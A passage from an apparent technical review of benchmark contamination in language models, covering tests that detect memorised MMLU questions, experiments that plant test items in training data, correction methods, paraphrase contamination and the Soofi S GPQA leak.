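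Deng and colleagues first removed questions whose options were closely related, since a model could infer a missing option from the others. On MMLU, ChatGPT reproduced the hidden wrong option exactly in 52% of cases, and GPT-4 in 57%. After they fine-tuned ChatGPT on the MMLU test set, its rate rose to nearly 100%. The test can therefore detect heavy exposure, but the experiment does not show how often a model would guess the hidden option in a question it had never seen.

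The audit applied both versions of the test to its 513 MMLU questions. For the hidden distractor, it counted a reply as a match if it shared at least half of the original distractor's words. For the blanked-out word, it hid the longest content word in the question and required an exact match. A question counted as contaminated for a model if the model passed either version.

| Model | Flagged by either task | Missing word restored | Distractor at least half matched | Distractor restored exactly |
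|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 62.1% | 37.6% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.1% | 50.0% | 37.6% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.6% | 0.0% | 76.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.4% | 60.0% | 43.5% | 19.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.6% | 54.3% | 37.0% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.7% | 57.8% | 42.7% | 21.4% |
| Average | 72.5% | 47.4% | 45.8% | 14.2% |

On average, the test flagged 72.5% of the questions, over five times as many as the audit's web search. The auditors attributed the gap to memorisation that a web search cannot detect. Memorisation may explain some of the gap, since their search was weak and *BenchMarker* found 45% of MMLU online. But most of it could come from how the auditors scored the replies.

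Counting partial matches makes a large difference, since models restored only 14.2% of the hidden distractors exactly. If the original is "a fall in the price level" and the model writes "a rise in the price level", five of the six words match, but the model may only have supplied the obvious opposite.

Some distractors can even be worked out exactly from the other options. Balepur and colleagues quote, as an example of bad question writing, a format with the options "Wrong, Wrong", "Wrong, Not wrong", "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong". Anyone who sees three of them can supply the fourth. The same is true of numbers at equal intervals. Deng and colleagues filtered out questions with closely related options, but the audit describes no such filter.

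Missing words are often even easier to guess. In "Which amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech?", the longest word is "Constitution", which a reader who has never seen the question can fill in. The audit sets the chance of a correct guess at about 0.002%, as if the model picked a word at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. Language models learn by predicting words from their context, so their success rate on unseen questions must be far higher.

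The audit has no control group of questions that the models could not have seen. If the test flags every question a model has memorised and a share *g* of those it has not seen, the share memorised is (*f* − *g*)/(1 − *g*), where *f* is the share of all questions flagged. With *f* at 72.5%, the model would have memorised 71% of the questions if *g* were 5%, but only 31% if *g* were 60%. The audit includes no measurement that would help to choose between these values of *g*.

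DeepSeek-R1's results also suggest a problem with the scoring. The model never restored a distractor or a missing word exactly, yet it had by far the most partial matches. The auditors attribute this to "distributed memorization", in which a model stores the gist of a question but not its wording. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek-R1 wrapped its answers in extra text, which would prevent exact matches and make partial ones more likely. It also scored only 29.2% on ordinary MMLU questions elsewhere in the audit, barely above chance, so the auditors' script may have misread its replies there too.

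As further support, the auditors note that their web search and the distractor test rank four groups of subjects in the same order, with science and engineering first. But two rankings of four groups would match by chance one time in 24, and some of the differences are tiny. For example, the test flagged 39.1% of social science questions and 38.0% of humanities questions. Science and engineering questions may also rank first because they have more numerical options, which are easier to guess.

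### A control with unseen questions

Islam and colleagues ran TS-Guessing with a comparison group. They had generated new multiple-choice questions from textbooks on machine learning, corporate finance and personal finance. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on these questions, on the machine-learning questions in MMLU-Pro and on two older finance benchmarks. They kept only questions whose options were numbers, formulas or phrases of up to five words. They showed each model the question and the options before the hidden one, and counted only exact matches.

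All three models restored far fewer distractors in the new questions than in the old ones, as expected if they had seen the old ones. But they still restored some in the new questions. Islam and colleagues suggest that the models inferred these from patterns in the options. This undermines the assumption that a model can restore a distractor's exact wording only from memory, so a tester has to subtract the success rate on unseen questions from the rate on the questions being checked.

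The new questions also don't match the old ones exactly. They have five options, while most MMLU-Pro questions have ten, so a model guessing a late option in MMLU-Pro has more earlier ones from which to infer a pattern. GPT-4-Turbo wrote many of MMLU-Pro's distractors, which another language model may find easy to predict. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the new questions and Claude Opus 4.6 checked them, which could have helped those two models guess the new distractors and made the gap look smaller. The MMLU-Pro group was also small, with 85 questions before the team removed those with long options. The comparison is evidence that the models had seen some of the older questions, but it can't show how many.

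Further training can also weaken the traces that all these tests rely on, so a negative result does not prove that a model has not seen the questions.

### Looking up answers during the test

When a model can search the web during an exam, the tester also has to check whether it looked up the answers. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) treats this as a growing risk, because testers increasingly evaluate models as agents with tools. The tester uses the log of the model's searches and the pages it opened to check each page for the question and its answer. The tester can then block the pages that contain them and run the exam again.

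In the test on medical MMLU items described earlier, the agent found such a page for nearly 8% of the questions. *BenchMarker* located 24% of the MMLU-Pro questions with a single query each, which gives a rough idea of how much an agent could find if it tried. A log is more direct evidence than any of the tests for exposure in training, because it contains the page itself. A common mistake is to count every such page as a gain, even though the model may already have known the answer.

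### What a positive result establishes

A reliable positive result shows that the model has seen test questions. If the check works item by item, it also estimates *c*, the share of items exposed, for the inflation formula. It does not estimate *r*, the chance that exposure corrects an error, because the model may have seen the question without its answer, forgotten it since, or been able to answer it anyway.

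The effect of exposure on scores can vary widely between benchmarks with similar signs of exposure. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* examined six benchmarks and found between 1% and 47% of each one's questions online. Models were generally much more accurate on the contaminated questions in ARC and HellaSwag, but contamination made little difference on MMLU.

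## How much exposure raises a score

Testers who know which questions a model has seen still have to find out how many of its answers changed as a result. The most direct way is to plant some test questions in the training data, hold others back, and compare the model's accuracy on the two groups. If the planted questions are chosen at random, the groups should be about equally difficult, so a large gap in accuracy must come from exposure. But training models this way is expensive, and researchers have mostly done it with small ones. For large finished models, they usually compare accuracy on the questions that a search has flagged as contaminated with accuracy on the rest, which is cheaper but much harder to interpret.

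### Planting questions in the training data

Bordt and colleagues mixed questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks. About 22% of the questions came from MMLU, and the rest came from six benchmarks that cover everyday reasoning, reading comprehension and school science. The team kept 10,000 questions out of the training text and inserted others into it at random points, each 4, 12, 36 or 144 times. The inserted questions had exactly the same wording as in the later test.

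The benchmarks contained many near-copies of their own questions, so a model could have seen a version of a held-back question in training. The team filtered out these near-copies, removing 4,423 of MMLU's 14,042 questions. As a check, they trained one model with heavy exposure to the planted questions and another with none. On the held-back questions, the exposed model scored 42.2% and the other scored 41.9%. Seeing the planted questions had therefore not helped the model with other questions, so the held-back group was a fair comparison.

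The main experiment used four models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as the Chinchilla amount after the model whose developers recommended it.

| Parameters | Held back | Seen 4 times | 12 times | 36 times | 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
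| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

These results give an estimate of *r*, the inflation formula's term for the chance that exposure corrects an error. For the largest model, four exposures removed about 32% of the errors it would otherwise have made, and 144 exposures removed about 90%. For the smallest model, four exposures removed only 10%. The team left out single exposures because early trials gave differences of one or two points, too small to measure reliably. They infer from the 774-million-parameter model's results that one exposure could add as much as 3 points.

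The same number of exposures raises a score more when the model is larger and less when it trains on more text. When all the models trained on 7 billion tokens, four exposures added 5 points for the smallest model and 20 for the largest. For the smallest model, twelve exposures added 18 points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of text and had no detectable effect at 15 times the Chinchilla amount.

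Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, found the same pattern in models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the training data included planted texts, among them MMLU questions repeated up to 256 times. The 8-billion-parameter model memorised less from a given number of copies when trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. It also needed fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter model to memorise a text. Commercial models are both larger and trained on far more text, so these results alone do not show whether such models would memorise more or less from the same number of copies.

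### How the effect fades

Training on more text reduces the effect of exposure because models forget. Bordt and colleagues planted questions only early in training, then continued with new text. After one further Chinchilla amount of text, the 124-million-parameter model still did better on every group of planted questions. After five, the advantage had disappeared, even for questions it had seen 144 times. Some of the advantage remained when training instead continued on the same 100 million tokens repeatedly, so forgetting seems to depend on new material.

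They also tested forgetting in OLMo-7B, a larger model with about 7 billion parameters. They inserted four of the benchmarks, not including MMLU, four times each into the training of a partly trained version. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, but the model lost 87% of that gain over the next 13% of the remaining training. The effect was no longer significant on two of the benchmarks and was about 2 points on the other two. Relative to size, a version with about one-sixth as many parameters forgot at a similar pace, since the larger model needed 5.9 times as many tokens to forget.

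Models forget training examples partly because of weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every training step. If the learning rate at step *i* is *γᵢ* and the decay setting is *λ*, each step multiplies the contributions of earlier steps by 1 − *γᵢλ*. Over many steps, the product of these factors approaches zero. In the experiments, models forgot even faster than this product predicts, so the researchers used it as a cautious estimate of forgetting in models that were too expensive for them to train. By this estimate, OLMo-7B has forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. The estimate does not show whether Llama 3 405B has forgotten any of the other 90%.

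*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the contamination experiment with a newer 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on about seven times the Chinchilla amount of text. Four exposures added about 1 point and 144 exposures added 19. These gains cut the model's errors by roughly 2% and 42%, compared with 32% and 90% for the earlier model of similar size.

The replication also gives some reason to doubt that models forget completely. Among questions planted only early in training, those repeated 144 times still had a statistically significant effect after five further Chinchilla amounts. Bordt and Pawelczyk conclude that the effect of such intensive exposure may never fade entirely. But the effect was also significant for questions repeated four times, and not for questions repeated an intermediate number of times. They attribute this pattern to differences between the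 groups of questions, which might also account for some of the effect at 144 repetitions.

### From small models to current ones

At the replication's rates, a current model that would score 88% on MMLU-Pro without exposure would gain about 0.3 points if it had seen four copies of every question, and about 5 points if it had seen 144 copies. These estimates hold only if a large commercial model responds to exposure as a small experimental one does.

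The replication's result may not hold for stronger models. The ordinary version of its model scored 27.8% on MMLU and 10.9% on MMLU-Pro, both close to chance. In the contamination experiment, the team checked only which answer text the model assigned the highest probability, so the model did not have to reason or name a letter. A stronger model could combine a partly memorized answer with real knowledge of the subject, and the *Hubble* results suggest that it would need fewer copies of a question to memorize any of it.

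The form of the copy may matter too. In *Hubble*, models were trained on WinoGrande questions in multiple-choice form, then tested on them as sentences with the blank filled in. They did worse on these than on unseen questions. MMLU-Pro changes the questions it takes from MMLU less than this, mostly by adding options, so a copy of the MMLU version may still help, though perhaps less than an exact copy.

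Timing is a bigger problem for the argument from forgetting. The *Hubble* team trained models with the planted texts in only one quarter of training. Models trained on the texts only in the first quarter showed no memorization of them at the end, while those trained on them only in the last quarter showed more than models trained on them throughout. Bordt and colleagues, however, found the strongest effect for questions whose copies were spread evenly over training. But they had placed the copies at random and sorted the questions by average position afterwards, so few questions can have had all their copies near the end. Neither result is reassuring for MMLU, since copies on many websites could turn up at any stage of training.

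Many developers finish pretraining with a smaller collection chosen to be rich in questions and answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, compares two versions of this final stage, each 100 billion tokens long. Scores on some benchmarks, including the reading tests DROP and SQuAD, were substantially lower with the version from which the developers had removed benchmark material. But they had also removed those benchmarks' practice questions, including more than 60,000 for DROP, so some of the decline may reflect less practice rather than not having seen the test answers.

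Late exposure can clearly raise scores, but it did little on other benchmarks. The same developers found that all of GSM8K had leaked into their data, yet the model trained on the leaked version scored no higher on GSM8K. The *Gaperon* team deliberately trained on test sets in the final stage and gained less than they had expected. Further exposure brought smaller and smaller improvements, and the models never reached perfect accuracy.

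Fine-tuning may also restore an advantage that seemed to have faded. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), researchers continued the pretraining of existing models and inserted five copies of test sets near the start. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored higher on GSM8K than a version that had not seen the test sets, but the gap closed with further training. Fine-tuning on the same kind of task reopened it. The researchers conclude that the later pretraining had hidden what the model learned from the test sets without erasing it. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, generally revealed more of this information than reinforcement learning did.

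This is a serious objection to relying on forgetting, because nearly all models on public leaderboards have been fine-tuned. Bordt and colleagues tested models only after pretraining, so an effect they could no longer detect might have reappeared if they had fine-tuned the models.

### When the model has to write the solution

The effect of exposure looks different when a model has to write an answer instead of choosing one. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained separate models of 34 to 344 million parameters on text that contained between zero and 3,162 copies of the test set from the MATH benchmark. This test set has 5,000 competition problems with full solutions.

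They measured accuracy and also loss, which falls as a model assigns higher probability to the correct solutions. A single copy lowered the loss markedly. To put this in perspective, the team fitted a curve to the losses of models trained with different amounts of computing power *C*:

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *C*₀ × *C*^(−*α*)

The constants *C*₀ and *α* describe how quickly the loss falls, and *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing power. For clean training text, *E* was 3.594, and nearly all the models that had seen even one copy of the test set had a lower loss. No amount of training on the clean text could match the effect of one copy if the curve holds for much larger models, but that is a long extrapolation from models this small.

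Accuracy, by contrast, stayed near the level of the clean models up to about ten copies and then jumped to near its maximum at around 100. When a model writes out a solution, it can go wrong at any step, so a modest rise in probability may not produce any extra correct answers. In a multiple-choice test, the right option only has to become slightly more probable than the others. This probably helps explain why the smallest model in the experiment by Bordt and colleagues gained 6 points from four exposures.

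Randomness in a model's choice of words also disrupted memorised solutions. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, from 0 to 1, accuracy roughly halved in models with little exposure but fell by a factor of up to 40 in heavily exposed ones. Long solutions were harder to reproduce than short ones. Further training on new text weakened the effect of exposure, as it had in the multiple-choice experiments.

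Fine-tuning on MATH's separate set of practice problems lowered loss on the test problems for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test and raised it for those that had seen more. The heavily exposed models seem to have lost some of what they had memorised, whereas fine-tuning in the Qwen experiment restored memorised material. The difference might be because the Qwen models had already been pretrained extensively before they were exposed to the test questions.

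On MMLU-Pro, the model writes out its reasoning, but the scoring script checks only the final letter. A model that has memorized the right option can therefore score the point even if its reasoning is wrong, so the need to write at length protects MMLU-Pro less than MATH against scores inflated by exposure.

### Comparing flagged questions with the rest

A tester cannot rerun a finished model's training without the test questions, so developers sort the questions into flagged and clean groups and compare the model's scores on each. For GPT-3 and GPT-4, OpenAI flagged questions by searching for matching strings of text in the training data, and found little overall effect on scores both times.

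Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, argue that such checks underestimate the effect because they flag the wrong questions. They compare ways of flagging by the estimated performance gain, which is the model's accuracy on the whole benchmark minus its accuracy on the clean questions. If a share *f* of the questions is flagged, this works out as:

gain = *f* × (accuracy on flagged questions − accuracy on clean questions)

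ConTAM gives each question a score between 0 and 1 for how much of it appears in the training data. It then tries different cut-offs and picks the one where the gain is largest relative to its standard error. The researchers applied it to 13 benchmarks and seven models whose training data they could search. The most reliable score overall was the length of the longest matching passage as a share of the question's length, with the correct answer included. On MMLU, the gain for the largest Llama 1 model was at least 10 points.

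That effect is large, but it depends on a loose definition of contamination. The method selected a cut-off of 0.08 for this model and benchmark, so a 100-token question would count as contaminated if nine consecutive tokens from it appeared somewhere in the training data. Many matches of that length are likely to be ordinary phrases or statements of the fact the question is about.

The comparison can also mislead because flagged questions may be easier. A famous quotation or a basic law of physics appears in many documents, so a question about it is more likely to match the training data, and a model is more likely to know the answer without having seen the question. If half the questions are flagged and a model answers 80% of them correctly, against 60% of the rest, its overall score is 70%, and the estimated gain from exposure is 10 points. The true gain would be zero if the flagged questions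 were easier and exposure made no difference.

Comparing accuracy on flagged and clean questions can also underestimate the gain from exposure. Suppose half the questions are flagged, exposure raises accuracy on them from 50% to 70%, and the model answers 70% of the clean questions correctly. The estimated gain is zero, although exposure has added 10 points to the overall score.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is correlational, and that trying many ways of flagging exposed questions could favour those that pick out easy questions. Choosing the cut-off with the largest gain makes this worse. Their method also cannot show that exposure had no effect, because it treats flagged questions that bring no gain as false alarms.

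By contrast, *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* found little difference on MMLU across more than 20 models. It flagged questions through a web search, which picks out different questions than searching the training data for short matching passages does. The two results therefore do not directly contradict each other, but they show how much an estimate depends on which questions are flagged.

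Meta used the estimated performance gain in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). On Natural Questions, a test built from people's search queries, Meta flagged 52% of the items but found virtually no effect on the score. For MMLU-Pro, it could not produce a useful estimate because matching on eight-token runs gave very high contamination scores even with stricter cut-offs. When nearly every question is flagged, too few clean ones remain for comparison. If only 5% of MMLU-Pro were left, or about 600 questions, a model's accuracy on them could easily be off by 2 points by chance.

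### An assumed gain

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* also gives estimated performance gains for MMLU, ranging from 3.0 to 5.4 points by subject group, and credits the method to Singh and colleagues. But these figures come from the auditors' fixed factor of 0.4, not from a comparison of accuracy on flagged and clean questions:

| Subject group | Reported accuracy | Share flagged | Accuracy × share × 0.4 |
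|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 72% | 10.3% | 3.0 points |
| Social sciences | 76% | 12.1% | 3.7 points |
| Professional subjects | 78% | 12.7% | 4.0 points |
| Science, engineering and mathematics | 74% | 18.1% | 5.4 points |

The auditors do not derive the factor of 0.4 from any measurement. Under their formula for the gain, exposure would add 5.4 points in science, engineering and mathematics only if accuracy were about 30 points higher on the flagged questions than on the others, or roughly 98% against 69%. The auditors could have checked this by running the models on both groups. Without that check, the 3 to 5 points are an assumption about the effect of exposure and should not count as evidence of it.

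### Testing the corrections

In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several corrections on the paired *Hubble* models, using the unexposed model in each pair to supply the clean score. They drew simulated tests of 500 questions from MMLU, 30% of which the other model had seen. The table gives each method's typical error in percentage points. For the last three columns, the team chose exposed questions that were easy, medium or hard, and the model had seen each one 64 or 256 times.

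| Method | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 29.2 |
| Estimated performance gain | 7.4 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 14.8 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Giving suspect questions less weight | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 4.1 | 22.3 |
| Combined method | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 15.4 |

When exposure was light, the uncorrected score was off by less than 2 points, and correcting it with the estimated performance gain made it much less accurate. The same happened when the exposed questions were easy. The model would have answered most of them correctly anyway, so removing them left a harder test and a score that was too low. When the exposed questions were hard, the uncorrected score was almost 30 points too high, and every method left a large error. This version of the performance-gain method identified suspect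 questions from the probabilities the model assigned to their text, so the figures do not directly test the overlap searches that Singh and colleagues used. But the same problem affects an overlap search when exposure depends on how hard a question is.

The combined method keeps suspect questions and adjusts the score for possible exposure. For each question, it estimates the probability *p* that the model has seen it and the probability *q* that the model would have answered it correctly without exposure. It estimates *q* using a different model's confidence in the correct answer. The question then contributes *p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × *y* to the corrected score, where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The more likely exposure is, the more this contribution depends on *q* rather than on the model's actual answer.

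To estimate *p* well, the tester needs some questions the model has definitely seen and some it has not. Wei and colleagues propose that developers plant a few test questions in their training data at known rates, which they call spiking. In their simulations, ten such questions were enough to calibrate the estimate of exposure, but predicting the correct answers took several hundred. The simulations covered only exact copies, and an outside tester cannot plant questions after the model has been trained.

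## Training on reworded questions and on the question type

Those estimates and corrections concern copies of the test questions. A developer can delete every exact copy and still train a model on reworded versions of the questions, or on thousands of other questions of the same type. Both kinds of training can raise the score, and a search for exact copies won't detect them.

Exact copies may be the smaller part of the problem for MMLU-Pro. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test of four open base models, which have not been fine-tuned. The testers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote other test questions, with options and answers, that were not in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 6.9% of MMLU this way and 34.6% of GPQA, an exam of graduate-level science questions, but only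 0.4% of MMLU-Pro. The other three models reproduced at most 0.5% of MMLU and none of MMLU-Pro. But the testers counted only complete, word-for-word matches, so a model trained on paraphrases of every MMLU-Pro question could also have scored zero.

### Training on paraphrases of MMLU

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, measured how much a model can gain from training on paraphrases alone. They had a language model reword each of MMLU's test questions, and reword it again if a check still found overlap with the original. They also reformatted long numbers and swapped full terms for abbreviations, since these can make a copy easy to detect. Then they trained two sizes of Llama 2 on the reworded questions 16 times over and tested the models on the originals.

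| Training material | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.3% | 54.8% |
| Question reworded, options unchanged | 88.5% | 89.9% |
| Question and options reworded | 82.0% | 85.9% |
| Question in Chinese, options unchanged | 91.1% | 93.7% |
| Question and options in Chinese | 74.3% | 80.9% |

After training on a fully reworded version of the exam, the larger model came within a point of GPT-4's 86.4%. In terms of the inflation formula, training on the paraphrases corrected about 69% of its errors. Training on a full Chinese translation also raised its score on the English exam by 26 points, so the gain did not depend on shared wording.

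A common filter, which searches for shared ten-word runs, found none of the paraphrases in a set of 200 pairs, half of them a question and its paraphrase and half random. An embedding search did better, but no single similarity cut-off suited every subject. A cut-off of 0.8 worked for abstract algebra but missed paraphrases in sociology, while 0.4 produced many false alarms in algebra. Yang and colleagues therefore used embeddings only to pick out the most similar training texts, then had GPT-4 judge whether each was a rewording. With this method they found reworded versions of 76 MMLU questions, about 0.5% of the test, in part of FLAN, a popular fine-tuning collection.

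The experiment shows how training on paraphrases can affect scores under extreme conditions. The team trained the models on paraphrases of almost the whole exam, 16 times over and with no other data, then tested them only on the original versions of those questions. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the models also got better at other questions.

### Reworded problems in real training data

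In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 to find out how common such texts are. They covered a 1% sample of its pretraining text and all of its fine-tuning data, about 260 gigabytes together. They count a training text as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve its problem is enough to solve the test question. This includes paraphrases as well as more general problems with the same solution.

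They looked for duplicates of questions from four benchmarks: MBPP (short Python tasks), CodeForces (competition programming), MuSR (murder mysteries) and ZebraLogic (logic grid puzzles). For the two programming benchmarks, they used embeddings to find the closest 0.1% of training texts for each question, took up to 100 of these from each dataset, and had Gemini 3 Flash judge them. Gemini 3 Pro then checked the pairs that Flash had flagged.

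Every MBPP problem and 75.9% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate. For example, one MBPP task is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contains a different function that does the same job. The search found no duplicates of MuSR but exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test, an error that Olmo's developers have since fixed.

The CodeForces figure is very sensitive to the judges' errors. With 100 candidates per question, if a judge wrongly flagged 1% of them, 63% of the questions would have at least one false duplicate. In a check against 190 human-labelled pairs, the first judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates, so the figure depends heavily on the second judge's corrections. The first judge also missed up to 30% of the real duplicates in one category, and the team searched only a sample of the pretraining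 text, so the true share could also be higher than reported. The MBPP result is more reliable, because about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates, far too many for errors of this size to explain.

Spiesberger and colleagues then tested the filters that developers had described for GPT-3, GPT-4, Olmo 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with some standard alternatives, on the duplicates they had found. The most effective filter, GPT-4's search for matching 50-character strings, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. All the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. These figures somewhat understate how well the filters work, since Olmo's developers had already filtered the data and had probably removed many of the easily detected duplicates. Even so, a developer can follow normal practice and leave nearly all the reworded problems in place.

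### Gains on questions outside the training set

The same team tested how training on semantic duplicates affects benchmark scores. They split each of three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on exact or semantic duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original questions from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions for the training examples. As a control, they tested the model on a related benchmark for each of the three: True Detective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP.

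| Training material | Score before | Half used in training | Other half | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR, same plots in new stories | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 28.3%, 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
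| MBPP, reworded | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

On MuSR, the model gained about 20 points on mysteries it had never seen in any form, as much as on those it had studied, so it didn't need to remember particular stories. The mysteries all come from one generator, and each asks which of two suspects is the murderer, so a model can learn to solve the type by practicing on other examples. Some of the gain seems to come from the worked solutions, because a better teacher model produced larger gains.

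Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation, meaning that the gain extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The evidence that it doesn't extend to related benchmarks is weak. The model scored close to chance on True Detective, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect, and ARC-Challenge tests science rather than logic puzzles. HumanEval is the control that best matches its benchmark, since both consist of short Python tasks, and training on the reworded problems raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points. For programming, at least, the model seems to have learned something it could use on another benchmark.

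The effect also varied. Training on paraphrases of ZebraLogic puzzles barely changed the score, while training on one combination of shuffling, substitution and paraphrasing lowered it by more than eight points. Olmo 3's original training data contained many of the ZebraLogic and MBPP problems, which makes both comparisons harder to interpret.

Half a benchmark is a lot to train on, so the team ran another experiment at a rate they consider natural. For a given MBPP problem, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of training texts were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 texts. To match this rate, they replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through this mixture, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 mysteries than versions trained on clean data.

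That rate is natural for MBPP, but the search had found no duplicates of MuSR. The team duplicated every mystery in the training half, so murder mysteries made up 5% of the whole mixture, enough to teach a model the question type. Part of Olmo 3's gap arose because the clean version got worse during training, falling from 57.4% to 51.0%. The two Qwen models had no such decline, so their results are better evidence that a modest share of similar puzzles can raise a score substantially.

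None of these experiments involved fine-tuning a model on MMLU or MMLU-Pro, where the effect of training on reworded questions probably depends on the subject. Training on a paraphrased question about one treaty should do little to help a model answer a question about another, so history scores would rise mainly on the questions that were paraphrased. Gains are more likely to spread among MMLU-Pro's engineering problems, because several of them may share a method.

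### A model trained on paraphrased GPQA questions

A case from July 2026 shows how paraphrased test questions can enter training unnoticed. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, an open model that a German consortium built with government funding. Late in training, the developers trained the model on ten passes through a collection called QA-base. They had meant to fill it with paraphrased training questions from 25 benchmarks, in English and German. Shortly after the release, people examining the published data noticed that it also contained paraphrased questions from GPQA's test set, including GPQA Diamond, its 198 best questions.

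The mistake happened because the script that built QA-base relied on dataset labels. Most benchmarks have a training part and a test part, but GPQA's makers published all of its questions as one file, which has the default label "train". EvalScope's *GPQA Diamond*, a documentation page for a testing tool, confirms this by listing "train" as the part to test on.

During the affected stage of training, the model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, a gain of about 22 questions. The developers were tracking its scores and saw nothing odd, because the rise was gradual and other scores were rising too. HumanEval rose by 18.3 points, and the science and mathematics part of MMLU by 9.0. The developers now say such slow inflation cannot be distinguished from real progress on a chart of scores.

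No version of Soofi S trained without the GPQA questions, so nobody knows how much of the rise they caused. But even if they caused all of it, exposure corrected only about 16% of the errors the model had been making. That is far less than in the Llama 2 experiment, probably because QA-base was about 0.05% of the text in this stage and the Llama models trained on nothing but paraphrases. It would still be a large distortion when developers compare models a few points apart. (The strongest models are well past this range. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), an archived leaderboard, has Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 95.45%.)

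In their reply, Droste and colleagues confirmed the finding and took responsibility for not checking what the label meant. They withdrew the GPQA Diamond results, recalculated the averages without GPQA for every model in their comparison, and released a corrected dataset. An audit found the same error with three other benchmarks, but they had not reported scores on any of those. They now keep a list of approved training files for each benchmark, which should prevent a repeat. They also screen their data for n-gram overlap with the tests, but judging by the results from Yang's and Spiesberger's teams, that screen would have missed most of the paraphrases.

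The corrected collection still contains paraphrased training questions from other benchmarks, as planned from the start. Droste and colleagues note that the training data of Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 includes similar material. They consider using such questions legitimate because the questions are not from the tests, but training on them can still raise test scores.

### Training on the test task

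Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this practice "training on the test task" and treat it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. The term covers any use of knowledge about the tests when preparing a model. Some developers mix question-and-answer examples into pretraining, and others rewrite ordinary text as questions. Developers can also do it indirectly, by choosing the mixture of training text that gives the best benchmark scores.

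They compared 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on MMLU. Technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023, so they divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023. Newer models might score higher simply because their developers used more computing power, so they fitted this equation:

*A* = *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + *θN* + *r*

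Here *A* is a model's accuracy, *C* is the computing power used in its pretraining, and *r* is the chance level. *c*ₑ marks the point where scores start to rise above chance, and *α* describes how fast they rise. *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so *θ* is the advantage of newer models at equal computing power. On MMLU, *θ* was about 7 points.

To correct for unequal preparation, they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, making three passes through the data, and then ran MMLU again. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and some rose more than ten points from chance level. The newer models' remaining advantage was small and not statistically significant.

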